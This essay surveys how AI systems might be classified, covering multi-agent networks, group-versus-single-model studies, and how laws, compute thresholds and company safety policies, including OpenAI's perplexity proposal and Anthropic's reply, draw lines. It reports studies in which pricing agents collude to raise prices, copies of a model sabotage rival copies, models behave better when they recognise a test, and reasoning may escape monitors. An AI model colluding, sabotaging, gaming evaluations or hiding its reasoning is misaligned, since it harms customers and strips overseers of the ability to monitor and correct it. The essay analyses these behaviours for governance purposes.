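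The behaviour depended on small details. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs when their instructions included a sentence telling them to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one run without it. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models from three providers and found large differences between them, but did not test whether agents from different companies could work together. They cite an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

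However, rival systems can cause harm without deliberately working together. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put small models from four companies in charge of four competing sellers for 200 rounds. The sellers could see one another's prices but could not communicate. Lee measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profit expected from ordinary competition, to 1, the profit of a monopoly. All-Claude markets averaged 0.79 and all-Gemini markets 0.72, while all-DeepSeek markets reached 0.24. All-GPT markets earned no extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

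Mixing the companies' models did not reliably restore competition. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they priced slightly below it. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had pushed prices up.

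These were cheap models with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently. Still, this result is closer to Schneider's concern than the Hugging Face attack is, because customers paid more and no one company controlled the outcome. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did. A network of rival systems may therefore need rules that apply to the whole network, as well as good behaviour from each member.

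Connected agents can also work against each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model, initially unaware of each other, received conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, though in 98% of runs with Mythos 5 the three eventually agreed to a truce.

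### Groups against single models

Patchwork AGI would look more likely if connecting agents reliably made them cleverer. Many studies seem to show that it does, but they often give the group several times as much computing power as the single model they compare it with, which answers only once. A fairer test lets the single model answer several times and takes its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies and found that, across them, groups of agents scored about 4 percentage points below single models that had several attempts or a similar budget. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated the question and 74.7% for a simple vote among five answers without debate. The extra answers therefore improved accuracy, while the debate reduced it.

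Discussion can do harm because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose each round corrects a fraction *a* of the wrong agents and misleads a fraction *b* of the right ones. If a proportion *p* are right beforehand, the change is:

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

In this model, a round of discussion lowers accuracy whenever *p*, the share of agents that start out right, is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of wrong agents it corrects and *b* is the share of right agents it misleads. The further *p* is above that threshold, the larger the drop. If a round corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the threshold is about 67%. A group that starts at 50% then improves to 55%, but one that starts at 80% drops to 76%.

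Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion can't add information about the answer if every agent has the same evidence. Discussion might still help agents use that evidence better, but the results on this conflict. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent matched or beat groups when both could do the same amount of reasoning. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro for two kinds of group using comparable compute. *PACE* found that debate did 1.5 points worse on the same test. Differences this small don't suggest that conversation between agents produces a much higher intelligence.

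Groups have a clearer advantage on very long jobs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes how researchers completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. No single agent comes close to this. One reason is that a model may make more mistakes as its working record gets longer. If an agent averages one error per 10,000 steps, it has a 37% chance of finishing 10,000 steps without any. If fresh agents with short records average one per 100,000, the chance is 90%.

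Groups can also search more widely. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The 45 agents processed about four times as much text, and half of the flaws they found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts of the programs that both searched, the two methods did about equally well for their cost.

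Most of these comparisons use copies of one model, so they don't directly test the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on members having different skills or knowledge. In another Anthropic experiment, which comes closer, each of four agents had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could choose correctly only by pooling them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups of other models tended to settle on whatever was suggested by the facts they all had. Complementary knowledge is therefore not enough for a group to choose well, though Mythos 5's large lead suggests that this weakness may shrink.

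Coordination also takes effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that one type of team needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested eleven models from seven providers. The weakest succeeded about half as often when they had to coordinate as when they worked alone, and the strongest also did somewhat worse. Better models may therefore make patchwork AGI easier to build, but they also make it less necessary because a single model can do more of the work.

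### A further kind of AI or a way of deploying it

A network doesn't need its own category if systems are classified by their abilities. Evaluators could give a team of agents the same tests as a single model and draw up the same kind of profile. The hypothetical team of three agents in the table is a savant system, and a single agent with the same abilities would be too. Schneider's definition also implies this, because it makes a global brain a hyperintelligent system and therefore either a savant system or a superintelligence.

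A network is better understood as a way of deploying the other kinds of AI than as a kind of its own. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each of their agents a private store, which stopped the agents from coordinating without any change to the models. The models in the Hugging Face attack likewise didn't become a different kind of AI when they found the message board.

How people deploy a model can affect its risks as much as its abilities do. Testing one isolated agent could not have shown that hundreds would take risks for one another, and testing one pricing model would not show how it affects prices in a mixed market. Developers can test large groups of their own agents, but they would need access to one another's systems to test a network that spans several companies.

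## How laws and company policies use these categories

Laws and company policies on AI have to classify systems to define which ones they cover. Most AI laws cover models based on how general they are and how much computing power went into them. The leading companies' safety policies cover models based on particular dangerous skills, which is closer to classifying them by ability profile.

### The EU's test of generality

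The European Union's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models to this group after considering, for example, how many tasks they can do without extra training, how autonomous they are, what tools they can use and how many users they have.

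These rules cover leading chatbots without anyone having to decide whether chatbots are AGI. A savant system's weaknesses don't exempt it, so a model that often invents facts is still covered if its training was large enough.

A specialised biology model usually falls outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The DNA model Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times the threshold, but it generates DNA sequences. The Act's criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission can apply those criteria only to general-purpose models. It could therefore designate a chatbot partly because it handles DNA well,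 but it could not designate a specialised model that handles DNA better and isn't general-purpose.

Other parts of the Act cover narrow systems, such as software that sorts job applications, according to their intended purpose. This approach gives little protection against misuse, because no developer would list weapon design as a purpose. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

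President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on general models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded this lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Once a model is in the EU's systemic-risk group, companies that follow the EU's 2025 code of practice assess its abilities separately for each of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

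### Counting training operations

Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, often far below it. Some of the models below it were among the most capable in the world.

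Better training methods explain the gap. If they cut the computing power needed for the same ability to a third each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take about 10²⁵ in 2026. Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but at that rate the new figure would be just as outdated two years later.

The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that regulate something measurable that no longer tracks what lawmakers care about. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, the threshold came to cover too many machines, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade. A fixed threshold for training has the opposite problem, because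 it covers too few models.

### Campaigners, officials and the word "superintelligence"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The institute described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and welcomed innovative AI tools.

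This wording allows AlphaFold, and also a savant system that is superhuman at hacking and poor at several other things. The wording would be hard to enforce as a law, because developers can't be sure before training which weaknesses a new model will keep. To stop anyone from building a superintelligence, regulators would have to forbid some savant systems too, and the short statement gives no test for choosing which ones.

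Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, gives more detail in *Keep the Future Human*. He would set tiers of regulation that get stricter as a system is strong in more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one, such as AlphaFold, would need no approval before training, and any later requirements would depend on its risks and uses. He would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and systems that perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second when running. The tiers fit different kinds of AI well, but McCandlish's disclosure weakens the case for the training cap. If leading models need less than a tenth of the permitted computation, a company could train much more capable ones without exceeding the cap.

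The US government uses the same word far more loosely. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*, November 2026). Agencies following the order would therefore use the term for spam filters as well as for any system that could outthink all humans.

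Changing a name can still have legal effects. The Institute for Law & AI points out that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. If official usage becomes common, a future law that banned "superintelligence" without defining it might cover almost anything or have no clear meaning.

### Company thresholds for separate skills

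The leading AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards when a model has particular abilities, whether or not it is an AGI. The table summarises the first serious threshold in each area, using the versions published in 2025.

| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher |
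| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps groups with modest resources cause severe harm | Adds severe harm by helping with major attacks | Substantially speeds up AI progress |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use such weapons | No formal threshold, but a commitment to monitor the skill | Does all the work of a junior remote researcher |

A model can cross one threshold without crossing the others. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which it rated below the thresholds for cybersecurity and AI research. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as having reached the cybersecurity threshold, but OpenAI did not treat it as having reached the one for AI research.

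Anthropic has since changed its policy, and by November 2026 its threshold for AI research could apply to speed-ups in progress that the company expected as well as those it had observed. In an amended securities filing that month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

AI companies' safety policies suit savant systems because one dangerous strength is enough to require safeguards, however weak the model is elsewhere. But each company chooses which skills count, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Their lists of skills differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The policies also apply only to the companies' own models, so a university can release a biological design tool without any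 of these checks.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In late 2026 the two companies with the most capable models publicly disagreed about whether the industry could use a single number to decide when to slow down. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to compare companies' models and set shared safety standards.

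Suppose a model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It gives the four tokens that actually appear probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens ½, ½, ¼ and ¼, for a perplexity of about 2.8.

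Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for completing tasks well.

OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 48%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects existing ways of checking models' behaviour to work less well by then. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,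 but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

That range may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate, or in nearly a year and a half at the slower one. The estimate is based on few models, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

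On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed general limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

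Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It covers a wide range of knowledge and, unlike many tests, has no maximum that strong models soon reach. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, so it could give early warning of skills nobody has thought to test. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations does not.

Next-token prediction is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at it. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time beat humans. A model far ahead of humans at predicting tokens may therefore be far behind them at planning or almost anything else.

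The average loss may also barely change when a model improves at a particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns dangerous virology, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1. Its overall loss falls by only 0.0001, a two-hundredth of the width of Pachocki's range. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

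### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's reported loss with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

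| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive Claude models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one.

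Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A company near the limit could stay under it by finishing pretraining in a way that left the loss slightly higher, or by training the model partly on a different objective, with little effect on the final model's ability. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would give up almost no revenue. To lower its score on a broad set of tests, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could more easily detect.

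Critics outside the companies disagree about how serious this problem is. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage results on a known dataset.

Even honest companies would need to measure loss on the same text and in the same unit. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees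 replied that such adjustments were easy.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining might push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier, because one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what people want. He compares four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

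OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so people can't monitor it. Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this but says the AI systems used as monitors can improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

### A single number or a profile

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. These measures come closer to a profile, but the capability score is, like loss, a single number. Neither that score nor perplexity on program code would detect a dangerous DNA model.

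OpenAI and Anthropic also each have an interest in which measure is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition written by a company that benefits from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be sound, but it isn't independent. OpenAI's measure would make Anthropic appear closer to any limit unless it were adjusted for tokens. Anthropic calculates its own capability scores, and it tests Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

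A single threshold is easiest to enforce when developers know the figure early. They can estimate training operations before training starts and measure loss before reinforcement learning, but they can only test a full profile once the model is finished. Profile tests are also expensive, depend on judgements such as what counts as significant help with a weapon, and can miss skills that nobody thought to include. Their main advantage is that they measure what a model could do to people, which a single number can fail badly to do, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show.

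A sensible compromise is to test every model above a single low threshold and use the results to decide which safeguards each one needs. The EU's rules already work roughly like this for general models. Testing some harmless models would cost money, but missing a dangerous one would be worse. Specialised systems need separate rules, such as Biden's lower threshold for biology, because no measure of general ability will reliably identify them.

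Stein-Perlman objects to any plan that limits only finished models, because companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited. He prefers limits on computing power, or a delay before companies can use new models. Kaplan also regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the amount used in one training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. A cap on the total computing power a company uses for research might therefore work where a threshold for single runs does not. But it would slow every kind of AI, including the specialised tools that campaigners want to keep.

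When a law uses a category, that shows the category is workable, but not that it corresponds to a real division among AI systems, and the same is true of the levels of car automation. If California lowered its threshold for "frontier models" from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, many more models would qualify without having changed.
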